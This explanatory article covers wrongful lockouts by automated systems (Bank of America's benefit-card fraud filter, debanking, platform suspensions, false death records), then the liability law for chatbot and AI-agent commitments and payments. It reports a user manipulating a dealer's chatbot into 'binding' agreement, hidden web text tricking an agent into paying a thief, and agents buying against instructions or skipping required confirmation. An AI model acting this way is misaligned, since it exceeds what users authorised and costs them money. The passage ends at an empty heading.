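Until late September 2020, the bank's staff might compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's address, look at footage from the cash machine or contact the customer, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022). The bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

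On 28 September 2020 the bank replaced those steps with a filter that automatically rejected a report and froze the account if the report met any of three indicators. The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025) describes the one indicator at issue in a later class action. It applied when a customer disputed a PIN transaction and said that someone else had obtained the PIN. In practice, every dispute over a cash-machine withdrawal triggered it.

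This was a fixed rule, with no predictive score. The bank's Californian cards had a magnetic stripe but no chip, and a criminal who tampers with a cash machine to copy the stripe can also film the customer typing the PIN, though the bank may have reasoned that a stranger would not know it. A rule that flags every disputed withdrawal cannot separate victims from fraudsters, so its precision is the share of those disputes that were dishonest.

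By 8 June 2021 the bank had rejected about 188,000 reports nationwide on the filter's result alone. In California it also ran the filter on reports its staff had already investigated and paid, and took back more than 11,000 refunds that were supposed to be permanent. The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that some of these decisions would be wrong. In an internal presentation that September, the bank had acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

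The number of genuine reports among those rejected is uncertain. The order treats the 188,000 reports as wrongly rejected but denies redress to anyone whom a state agency finds ineligible for benefits, so some of the reports presumably came from fraudsters. ABC7 News, a local television station, reported in 2021 that the bank had received about 250,000 fraud claims on the cards in California during the pandemic and rejected 150,000. About 27,000 people appealed, and more than half of them, about 15,000, won refunds. Those appeals reversed about one in ten of the rejections.

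### How a frozen account stayed frozen

A freeze stopped the customer from spending the balance and the state from paying in new benefits. In California the bank wrote to customers that it had closed their claim because it suspected fraud and that they could ask it to reconsider, but it did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a second letter several days after freezing an account, though in some cases it did not send one.

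The bank took reports of theft on these cards only by telephone, not online or at its branches. Callers had to go through a general call centre to reach the claims team, where the average wait that autumn was over an hour. The bank advertised help at all hours, but the claims team closed at night and on Sundays.

To unfreeze their accounts, customers had to prove their identity to California's Employment Development Department, which administers the benefits. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. Bank of America had met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not tell it about the filter or the freezes in advance. The bank says it thought the department was better placed to verify identities, which is a fair point in principle, since the state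 had received the applications.

Until March 2021 the bank made exceptions only for people whose hardship its executives heard about through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Diane Davis of San Leandro lost $7,000 from her card, received a form letter and could not use her account. The bank refunded her after ABC7 News asked about her case. Others went weeks or months without their benefits, and the CFPB found that some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

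On 18 March 2021 the bank switched from freezing accounts to blocking cards. A block also stops all spending, but the customer can lift it by proving their identity to the bank directly. The automatic rejections went on until June, when a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, issued an injunction. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2021), it barred the bank from considering the filter's result in its investigations and from refusing a claim without a written explanation. Chhabria called the harm "irreparable" for people who relied on the benefits for food and rent.

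### Penalties, redress and a coming trial

In July 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, to be paid into a fund for victims. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million, to be paid to the Treasury. The bank also had to repay the money it had wrongly refused to refund and add a lump sum for the harm people suffered while they had no access. People with larger losses could send evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB estimated that these payments to customers would total hundreds of millions of dollars (*Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*).

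The lump sum went further than HMRC's compensation, because the bank owed it to every affected customer without proof of loss.

The CFPB also barred the bank from rejecting reports or freezing benefit accounts based "solely" on the result of an automated filter. The bank must consider all the relevant information it holds. Without that requirement, a quick glance by an employee might have been enough to comply.

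The OCC ended its order in June 2026, according to Reg Report's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026). The class action continues on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians. In June the bank asked the court to break up the classes, arguing that new evidence of benefits fraud made the claims impossible to try together, according to Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*. In August 2026 the court refused to decide the plaintiffs' main claims in the bank's favour without a trial, as their lawyers report in Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*. The judge thought a jury should consider whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression, which could lead to punitive damages, but nobody has yet found the bank liable. A similar suit in Nevada is going ahead,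 according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

Like Bank of America, U.S. Bank froze benefit cards, using new criteria it introduced in the summer of 2020. The CFPB found in *U.S. Bank National Association* that the bank gave eligible cardholders no adequate way to prove their identity and regain access promptly. The CFPB ended its order in September 2025, after the bank paid redress and a $15 million penalty, according to Orrick (2025).

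### The case for acting first

Bank of America told the court in 2021 that reopening the rejected claims would "put staggering amounts of money back into the hands of criminals". Its argument depends on the provisional refund a bank must give if it cannot finish its investigation within ten business days. A fraudster can withdraw that money before the bank establishes the facts. For the bank, a wrongful payment is harder to reverse than a wrongful refusal, because it can repay an honest customer later but will probably never recover money from a fraudster.

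A declaration filed for the bank cites an estimate by California's State Auditor of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021. That figure covers people who improperly obtained benefits from the state, so it does not measure how many reports of theft were false.

British banks face a similar pressure, because customers also complain when a bank lets too many payments through. MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025* reports that around 20,000 of these complaints, all about fraud and scams, came from people who had authorised the payment themselves.

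The speed at which stolen money can move is a good reason to block it quickly, but it does not explain why an honest customer should need months to regain access. The blocks that Bank of America adopted in March 2021 stopped spending just as fast as the freezes had. An impostor with a stolen identity might pass the bank's own check, which would be a reason to send customers to the state instead, but only if they could reach the state by telephone.

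From 4 October to 2 December 2020, flagged accounts stayed open when the bank had meant to freeze them. Comparing its losses in those two months with its losses before and afterwards would be the most direct test of how much the freezes saved.

### Why banks close accounts without giving reasons

Bank of America had to send a letter about each disputed payment, but a bank that closes an ordinary account over suspected crime may tell the customer almost nothing. These suspicions often start with software that applies rules or scores to transactions, though staff may then review the case.

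Secrecy laws partly explain why banks don't tell customers the reason for freezing or closing an account, since saying nothing is the safest course for the bank. Banks must report suspected money laundering and similar crimes to the authorities in a suspicious activity report, and American law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed one. In Britain, alerting the customer, known as "tipping off", can be a criminal offence, and the National Crime Agency lists it among the breaches of confidentiality it deals with.

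In the United States, that excuse became weaker in September 2026, when FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crime unit) and banking regulators issued the *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026). Banks had asked how much they could tell customers during a fraud investigation. Under the statement, Banking Dive reports, they may discuss the underlying facts and transactions, and may tell customers that they have closed an account or rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud. They must still keep the suspicious activity report (SAR) itself confidential. The law firm Sidley points out that the statement does not require any particular explanation, so an American bank that gives no reason may be choosing not to.

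British customers may also have to wait while the bank seeks permission to move their money. A firm that suspects money is criminal can ask the authorities for a defence against a money laundering charge before it goes ahead with a transaction. Firms made 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, out of 866,616 suspicion reports, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Decisions took 2.8 days on average, and the authorities withheld consent for £382.6 million, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The average excludes the time a bank takes before it asks. Even a short wait can make a customer miss a rent payment if the bank cannot explain the delay to them.

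In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require a firm that ends a contract made on or after 28 April 2026 to give 90 days' notice, specific reasons and information on how to complain. Older contracts keep the two-month notice period, with no general duty to give reasons. The rules cover account closures but not temporary freezes.

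The firm owes the customer no notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with serious crime. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025), the Treasury first proposed the stricter test of reasonable belief but lowered the threshold after firms objected that it would be too hard to meet. An honest customer whom fraud software has flagged may therefore still be told nothing, although that customer probably needs an explanation most.

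The cost of manual review gives banks a further reason to close first. Suppose that a flagged customer, if honest, would bring the bank £40 in future profit, that a proper review costs £60, and that nine in ten flagged customers are honest. If the review always gets the right answer, it preserves £36 of profit on average and costs £60, so the bank does better by closing every flagged account. In general, a review pays for itself only if

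*h* × *V* > *c*

where *h* is the share of flagged customers who are honest, *V* is the profit from keeping one and *c* is the cost of the review. The customer's own loss does not enter into it. These amounts are only illustrative, and UK Finance, the banks' trade body, said in 2024 that banks close accounts only after extensive review. Outsiders can't easily check, because the reasons are secret.

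### What complaints about closures can show

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, may examine a bank's reason for closing an account even if the customer never sees it. The ombudsman asks the bank for a clear explanation and supporting evidence, and can tell it to reopen the account or pay compensation, according to the service's *Bank account closures*. But the bank first has eight weeks to answer the complaint itself, which is a long time for someone whose wages went into that account.

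The ombudsman received almost 3,900 complaints about closures in the year to April 2024 and ruled for the customer in 36% of the cases it decided, according to Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*. Like the overturn rate in Medicare Advantage, the 36% covers only decisions that people contested. Britain's biggest banks closed the accounts of more than 140,000 businesses in 2023, and businesses made just over 600 of the complaints, or roughly one for every 230 closures, though the periods do not match exactly. The ombudsman can also uphold a complaint because the bank gave too little notice, even if the bank's suspicion was sound.

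Trends in complaints are also hard to interpret. The 3,900 complaints were a 44% rise, in the year after the politician Nigel Farage publicised the closure of his own account. The ombudsman's chief executive thought that banks' behaviour might have contributed, but that media interest probably had too. In April 2025 the service began charging professional representatives £250 a case after their first ten. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports that complaints of all kinds fell from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 a year later. Representatives of all kinds brought 45% of cases in the spring quarter of 2025 and only 10% a year later, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service, so the fall in complaints doesn't show that financial firms were doing their jobs better.

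### Mistaken suspensions on online platforms

Platforms use trained classifiers, fixed rules and human moderators to suspend accounts, and a user can rarely tell which was responsible. The strongest evidence of error comes from the companies' own admissions. In May 2025, Pinterest acknowledged that an internal error had led it to deactivate accounts, but denied that AI moderation was the cause. In June, Facebook's owner, Meta, acknowledged that a technical error had affected some Facebook groups.

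Users alleged a much bigger problem at Meta. Hundreds of people told the BBC that summer that they had wrongly lost accounts, some after Meta accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Tens of thousands signed a petition in which they blamed automated moderation. Meta restored several accounts after reporters asked about them, which is good evidence of a mistake in those cases. It said that people could appeal and denied a wider problem. The petition doesn't prove there was one, because anyone can sign it, including people Meta suspended for good reason.

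In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly because users who appeal cannot explain their side or supply evidence. This supports the complaint that appeals are inadequate, but it does not establish how many suspensions were wrong. In December Meta conceded that its support had not always met expectations and began testing an AI assistant to help people recover their accounts.

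An assistant of this kind can also make it harder for customers to get help. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes how Amy Pollick asked PayPal for help after hackers stole the $125 in her account. The company's assistant, which identified itself as generative AI still in testing, offered to connect her to a person. She accepted four times, and each time it repeated the offer. This is one customer's experience, and PayPal did not cause the original loss. Elliott, a consumer advocate, argues that new US state laws on human review would not help Pollick because they cover decisions about matters such as credit, housing and health care.

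### Living people recorded as dead

An administrative system can lock people out without making any prediction, as when it wrongly records a living person as dead. The US Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, receives about three million reports of deaths a year from states, funeral homes, families and others. In 2025 it said that less than a third of 1% of these needed correction. That would be up to about 10,000 living people a year, counting only the errors that somebody noticed.

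A false death record causes damage when it is shared, though each institution acting on it may be following its own rules correctly. The agency stops the pension, and Medicare cover can end with it. The government asks the bank to return any payments made since the supposed death. Banks and credit bureaus that receive the data may close accounts or mark the person's credit file as deceased.

In early 2025, a bank wrote to the wife of Ned Johnson, an 82-year-old from Seattle, and took back about $5,200 in benefits, which is how he learned he was listed as dead. According to the Seattle Times, he got the record corrected only after going to a Social Security office in person. The agency can give people wrongly listed as dead a letter to show other organisations, but they may have to take it to each one that copied the mistake.

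The Trump administration used this effect on purpose in April 2025. The press reported that it had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the death records, expecting that losing bank accounts and legal work would push them to leave the country. Officials said that the people on the list had criminal records or links to terrorism. The plan relied on other organisations acting on the entries without checking whether the people were dead.

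### How a lockout blocks its own appeal

Many of these people could have cleared up the mistake quickly by proving their identity or showing that a payment was legitimate, but the lockout itself, or the rules around it, prevented them from doing so.

| Lockout | What the person had to show | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America freeze | Their identity | A state department that resolved 1% of its calls |
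| British closure over suspected crime | That their payments were innocent | No duty to tell them which payments looked suspicious |
| Facebook or Instagram suspension | That they had broken no rule | An appeal with no room for evidence, in the Commission's preliminary view |
| False death record | That they were alive | Banks and agencies that relied on the shared record |

This also distorts what an organisation learns about its own mistakes. If customers cannot get through to contest a freeze, the bank records few successful appeals, so a bad filter looks accurate, and making appeals harder would make it look even more accurate.

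People who regained access often did so through a route that did not depend on the account, such as contacting a reporter or legislator or visiting an office. Bank of America could evidently restore access when its executives took an interest, but that helped only customers who knew whom to approach. The CFPB therefore required the bank to let Californian customers verify their identity at its branches. Such a route has to be secure, because a thief trying to take over an account will also claim to be its locked-out owner. A clerk who can compare a face with a passport has a reasonable chance of telling the owner from the thief, but a platform without branches needs another way to check identity.

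## Court rulings and payment disputes over commitments made by automated agents

When a company's software promises a refund or sells goods at the wrong price, the other party may have a claim against the company. In cases about chatbots and fixed-rule trading programs, courts have mostly settled such disputes with old rules on contracts and careless statements. Few cases so far have dealt with payments by language-model agents. Lawyers in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* think these payments could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

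### When a program's output binds the company using it

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an employer must honour a deal that an employee made without approval if the employer's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee could make it. For example, a shop must honour a discount that its assistant was forbidden to give, because the shop put the assistant behind the till.

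The doctrine does not strictly cover software, because the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. This treatment can be worse for the deployer. An employer can sometimes escape a deal by showing that an employee obviously lacked the authority to make it, but a company could hardly make the same argument about a tool such as a fax machine.

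A court decides whether words amount to a promise by considering how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood them. The speaker's private intention does not matter, so a deployer cannot defend itself by arguing that its program had none. But the same test also protects deployers from tricks. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website, told its chatbot to agree with everything and to call each answer legally binding. Bakke then offered one dollar for a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. No reasonable person in Bakke's position would have thought that the dealer had really agreed to sell the car at that price.

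An offer that looks serious may still not bind the seller if the buyer knows it is a mistake. In 2003 a Singapore retailer's website listed a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66, and six people ordered 1,606 of them, which the website confirmed automatically. The courts held the contracts void because the buyers had known that the price was wrong.

### American and UN rules on automated contracts

Legislators passed laws on automated contracts long before language models existed, mainly to stop people from getting out of one just because no human had looked at it.

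| Rules | If no person reviewed the deal | If something went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), in force in every US state except New York | Two programs can still form a contract | A person who makes a slip when dealing with a program can cancel if the program offered no chance to correct it, and if they report it promptly and keep no benefit |
| E-SIGN Act (2000), US federal law | The contract is valid if the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind | No special rule |
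| UN Convention on Electronic Communications (2005) | The contract is not invalid for that reason alone | A person can withdraw a typing error on similar conditions |
| UN Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | The same, and the action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed otherwise | The other side cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this |

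The rules from 1999 to 2005 protect a human who types 100 instead of 10 into someone else's website, but not a customer whose own agent makes the same mistake or a company whose program misquotes a price. The 2024 model law covers these cases, but it takes effect only in countries that enact it.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot said that the airline had reduced bereavement fares and that people who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted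 by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small claims tribunal. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

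Rivers then went through the elements of negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for a careless false statement:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, since customers need not check one part of a website against another.
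5. Moffatt lost money as a result, having flown at the last minute only because of the expected discount.

Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (On the tribunal's own figures the damages should have been C$670.88. Two of its sums are out by C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.)

Rivers did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract. A claimant in contract can recover what the promise was worth without proving carelessness. For a negligent misstatement, which is a careless false statement, the claimant can in principle recover only what they lost by believing it. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly offers a £900 laptop for £500, and the customer buys a £30 case before the shop refuses to sell. The shop would owe the customer £400 if the offer was binding, but only £30 if it was a negligent misstatement.

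Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the market value of the tickets, so Moffatt received roughly what he would have if the promise had been enforced. That valuation is open to question because, without the chatbot's answer, Moffatt would not have paid full fare at the last minute, and nobody knows what the alternative would have cost.

The need to prove carelessness could also help other deployers. A company whose chatbot gave an occasional false answer despite being tested on thousands of questions would have a better defence than Air Canada, which told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. A contract term might also protect a deployer, but Rivers did not have to decide whether Air Canada's tariff did so, because the airline never filed the relevant part. The decision binds no other court, though lawyers cite it widely.

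### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

In a Chinese case reported in January 2026, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received a wrong answer. When Liang objected, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan if its information proved false and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that a chatbot cannot make a legal commitment of its own and that the company behind it had never shown any intention to be bound by the chatbot's offer. It also found that the company had adequately warned users about errors.

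In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and soon established that the statement was untrue. The ruling depended on whether a reasonable reader would have taken the output at face value. A similar question arises in disputes over commitments made by automated agents, although this case did not involve one.

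These results are consistent with Moffatt's. An airline knows its own refund policy, and its chatbot described a plausible one. A user has much less reason to think that a chatbot's developer pays compensation for wrong answers about a university. The warnings probably also matter less when the deployer is describing its own products, because the customer has no better source.

People who rely on a government chatbot may have weaker rights. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that wrong advice from a federal employee could not entitle a retired Navy welder to a disability payment that the statute denied. The same reasoning would presumably apply to wrong advice from software. A taxpayer who files late because of a tax office chatbot's false assurance that there was no penalty might therefore still owe one unless the office waives it.

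### Quoine v. B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it failed to make necessary changes to its systems, and the program that normally supplied many of the exchange's buy and sell orders stopped working. With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. The software then automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether on their behalf at the best price available.

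The best price came from a trading firm, B2C2, whose fixed-rule program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The trades went through at about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin, then worth more than US$3 million, for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. It kept both sides' accounts, so it could do this by changing the entries. But under its terms a filled order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had believed they were buying at around the market rate and B2C2 must have known that.

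Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020 by four judges to one. Because a program has no state of mind, the majority considered what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew when writing it and anything he learned before the trades. The contracts would fail if Boonen had known, or in some circumstances should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such an offer, and had set out to exploit that. Boonen had chosen the price as a safeguard and had not foreseen these events. The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would function, not about the terms of the trades.

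The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, argued that the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that any such trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once, so he would have let the reversal stand.

The majority's approach gives traders certainty, which matters a great deal on an exchange where programs make thousands of trades a day. Quoine was also an unsympathetic defendant, because it had caused the fault and written the term. But the outcome depended on nobody at B2C2 watching the trades. A human dealer who sold ether at 10 bitcoin while the market stood at 0.04 would have known something was wrong, as the six printer buyers did.

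### When nobody wrote the terms

The majority was considering deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Boonen had typed the figure 10 and could explain why. A language-model agent can agree to prices and conditions that nobody typed, and the court did not have to decide whose knowledge would count in that case.

Suppose a firm asks its agent to restock office equipment cheaply. The agent finds a wholesaler that has mistakenly listed £600 printers at £6, and orders 500 of them. The developer who trained the model had never heard of the wholesaler, the supplier that configured the agent had not thought about misprints, and the employee who set the task did not see the price. If a court looked only for a programmer who knew of the mistake, it would find nobody, and the wholesaler would have to supply £300,000 worth of printers for £3,000. A human buyer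 who knowingly placed the same order could not hold the wholesaler to that price, so the rule would give firms a reason not to check what their agents buy.

The majority's test works better when the instruction reveals the intention. An employee who tells the agent to hunt for pricing errors and order before the seller notices has the knowledge the majority looked for. The agent's log may also contain a remark that the price looks like a misprint. A court might attribute that remark to the firm, as it would an employee's knowledge, but a model's written reasons do not reliably show how it made a choice.

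Mance's test and the 2024 model law fit such agents better, because neither depends on finding a programmer. Under the model law, the firm could not rely on the sale if the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected it and the firm should have known this. Buyers would, however, have less certainty about real bargains. A printer at 1% of its usual price is an obvious mistake, but one at 60% might be a mistake or a clearance sale.

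### The $10,000 conversion

With payments, the money may also be gone before anyone can argue about the contract. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines a customer who tells an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads the parameters, places a leveraged bet instead, and loses the money.

With leverage, the customer puts down only part of the value of a position. American rules allow leverage of up to 50 to 1 on major currencies, so $10,000 can support a position of $500,000. If the exchange rate moves 2% against the customer, the loss is 2% of $500,000, or the entire $10,000. On an ordinary conversion of $10,000, the same movement would lose the customer about $200.

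The customer's bank must refund the money only if the payment was unauthorised. According to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), American protections for card payments and bank transfers generally don't cover payments made by someone the customer authorised to use the card or account. The customer bears the loss at first and has to try to recover it from that person.

For bank accounts, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. The leveraged bet seems to fit this definition, since the customer never agreed to it. But the regulation excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the means of access, such as a password, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary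 applies this exclusion even when that person exceeds the authority the customer gave, and its examples are relatives and co-workers. For credit cards, a payment is authorised if the person making it had even apparent authority, which someone holding the customer's card details will often have.

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as one. If it does not, a court could treat the agent as the customer's own tool, or treat the company that provides it as the person who received access. The payment would probably count as authorised either way.

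| What happened | Likely treatment of a transfer from a US bank account |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the customer and used a login the customer had shared | Authorised, so the customer bears the loss at first |
| The agent made another transfer after the customer told the bank to block it | Unauthorised |
| A thief stole the login from the agent's provider | Probably unauthorised, since the customer did not give the thief access |
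| Hidden text on a website tricked the agent into paying a thief | Unclear, as the agent had access but the thief directed the payment |
| The bank sent the wrong amount | An error that the bank must correct |

Even this may cover only the transfer from the bank to the currency broker. The bet itself may fall outside the act, which generally exempts transfers for buying or selling regulated securities and commodities.

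The customer could sue the agent's provider for breach of contract or negligence, so Lichtenberg goes a little too far in concluding that nobody currently has to repay the customer. But Quick and colleagues note that some developers disclaim liability in their licence terms, and a lawsuit over $10,000 may not be worth the cost. Many of the people they interviewed favoured treating an AI agent's failure like a human agent's mistake, which would leave the customer and provider to settle the loss between them. This would spare banks and merchants that did nothing wrong, but the customer would lose the quick refund that makes card payments fairly safe.

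### Recording what the user allowed

A bank can often see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's report from a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). To address this, payment protocols use a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the customer approved.

Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Under the protocol, a user who is present at the purchase signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

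Without such a record, an old permission can defeat a new instruction. In an example from August 2026 by Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. This can happen as follows:

1. Weeks earlier, the user gave the agent's app permission to shop through their account. The app holds an access token, a piece of data that the shop's system accepts as proof of that permission.
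2. The user now gives the narrower instruction not to buy, which only the agent's provider receives.
3. The agent goes to checkout and presents the token, which is still valid.
4. The shop's system accepts it and charges the user.

Afterwards the provider can show the instruction, the shop can show the order and the payment service can show the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

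Luitel proposes that the provider turn each user's request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, for example fifteen minutes of searching and no purchase. The user approves these limits, the provider signs them, and a reference number for the task accompanies every request to another company. The shop checks the limits before taking payment. Shops would have a reason to cooperate even though the check sometimes loses them a sale, because under card network rules they usually bear the loss when a customer disputes an online payment.

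The weak point is probably the user's approval. If the software turns "find me a shirt" into permission to buy one, the user has to spot the mistake on a confirmation screen. Quick and colleagues warn that constant consent prompts lead people to accept defaults without reading them. The signed record would then show that the user agreed to the purchase, which could leave them worse off in a dispute.

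AP2 supplies some of the records that Luitel wants, but it does not determine who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. The bill would not expressly require records that connect the companies involved. NIST's first project on agent identity covers agents that work inside one organisation and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

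Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies have proposed a way to cover the loss itself. Under their Agentic Risk Standard, which Lichtenberg describes, a neutral account would hold the agent provider's fee until someone had verified the work. The provider would have to post collateral before handling a customer's money, and an insurer could promise, for a premium, to repay the customer. If an agent lost the full $10,000 once in every 2,000 conversions, an insurer would need at least $5 per conversion to break even. The researchers acknowledge that estimating this failure rate is the hard part. An agent's record on small conversions may also be a poor guide to its behavior in a market crash, when many customers would claim at once.

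### Why large banks shut out outside agents

In October 2026, several large American financial firms confirmed that they were blocking other companies' agents from customers' accounts. The table draws on *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) and *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026).

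| Firm | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Citi | No outside agent may log in or make transactions; some approved services can read account data |
| Bank of America | Limits access until it has worked out who is liable; wants a human to approve money leaving an account |
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents until its own protective tools are ready |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents; has seen no "rogue" ones |
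| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, though there are not many |

Agents had been logging in with passwords that customers gave them, which most banks forbid. Sources told Mills that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions, or whether the agent had permission to access the account. Some agents had telephoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their instructions.

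This is weak evidence of actual harm, because the sources are mostly anonymous and a bank that cannot see a customer's instructions cannot easily tell when an agent has departed from them. JPMorgan warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents, but Morgan Stanley had observed none. Still, liability alone gives banks a reason for caution. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a bank cannot treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer shared the login, so many customers might learn only after a loss that they had lost their usual protection.

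Banks could also lose cheap deposits. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and an agent could automatically move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $5,000 in checking would earn roughly $160 to $245 more a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu reports an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on this money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. American lenders have raised such outflows with regulators.

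These motives are hard to separate because blocking agents serves all of them. A bank worried only about theft and mistakes could let agents move money to another account in the customer's own name, where most errors would be fairly easy to correct. If banks still block these transfers once their protective tools are ready, that will be a good indication that keeping the deposits matters to them.

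### The case for letting agents in

Agent providers argue that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Perplexity, an AI company, made this argument after Amazon sued it in November 2025 over a browser that shops for users, comparing the software to an assistant the user has hired. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon, reasoning that the user's permission did not replace Amazon's, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold. The banks' position is similar to Amazon's, although a mistaken bank transfer is usually harder to correct than a mistaken purchase.

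Providers can also point to their own safeguards. According to Quick and colleagues, OpenAI designed the agent it launched in 2025 to ask for approval before a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Such safeguards may not be reliable, since agents in tests have sometimes acted without the confirmation they were supposed to seek.

The providers' best argument may be that the bans could make customers less safe. Customers who want an agent to pay their bills but have no approved way to let it may hand over their password, which gives the agent access to everything. A bank could instead issue a limited permission that the customer could cancel at any time, for example to pay three named companies up to $500 a month. Bank of America says it is working with agent providers to avoid cases in which customers cannot trace money that an agent has moved. Several bank executives told Mills that they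 would need to find a middle ground.

### Who pays when someone hacks the agent

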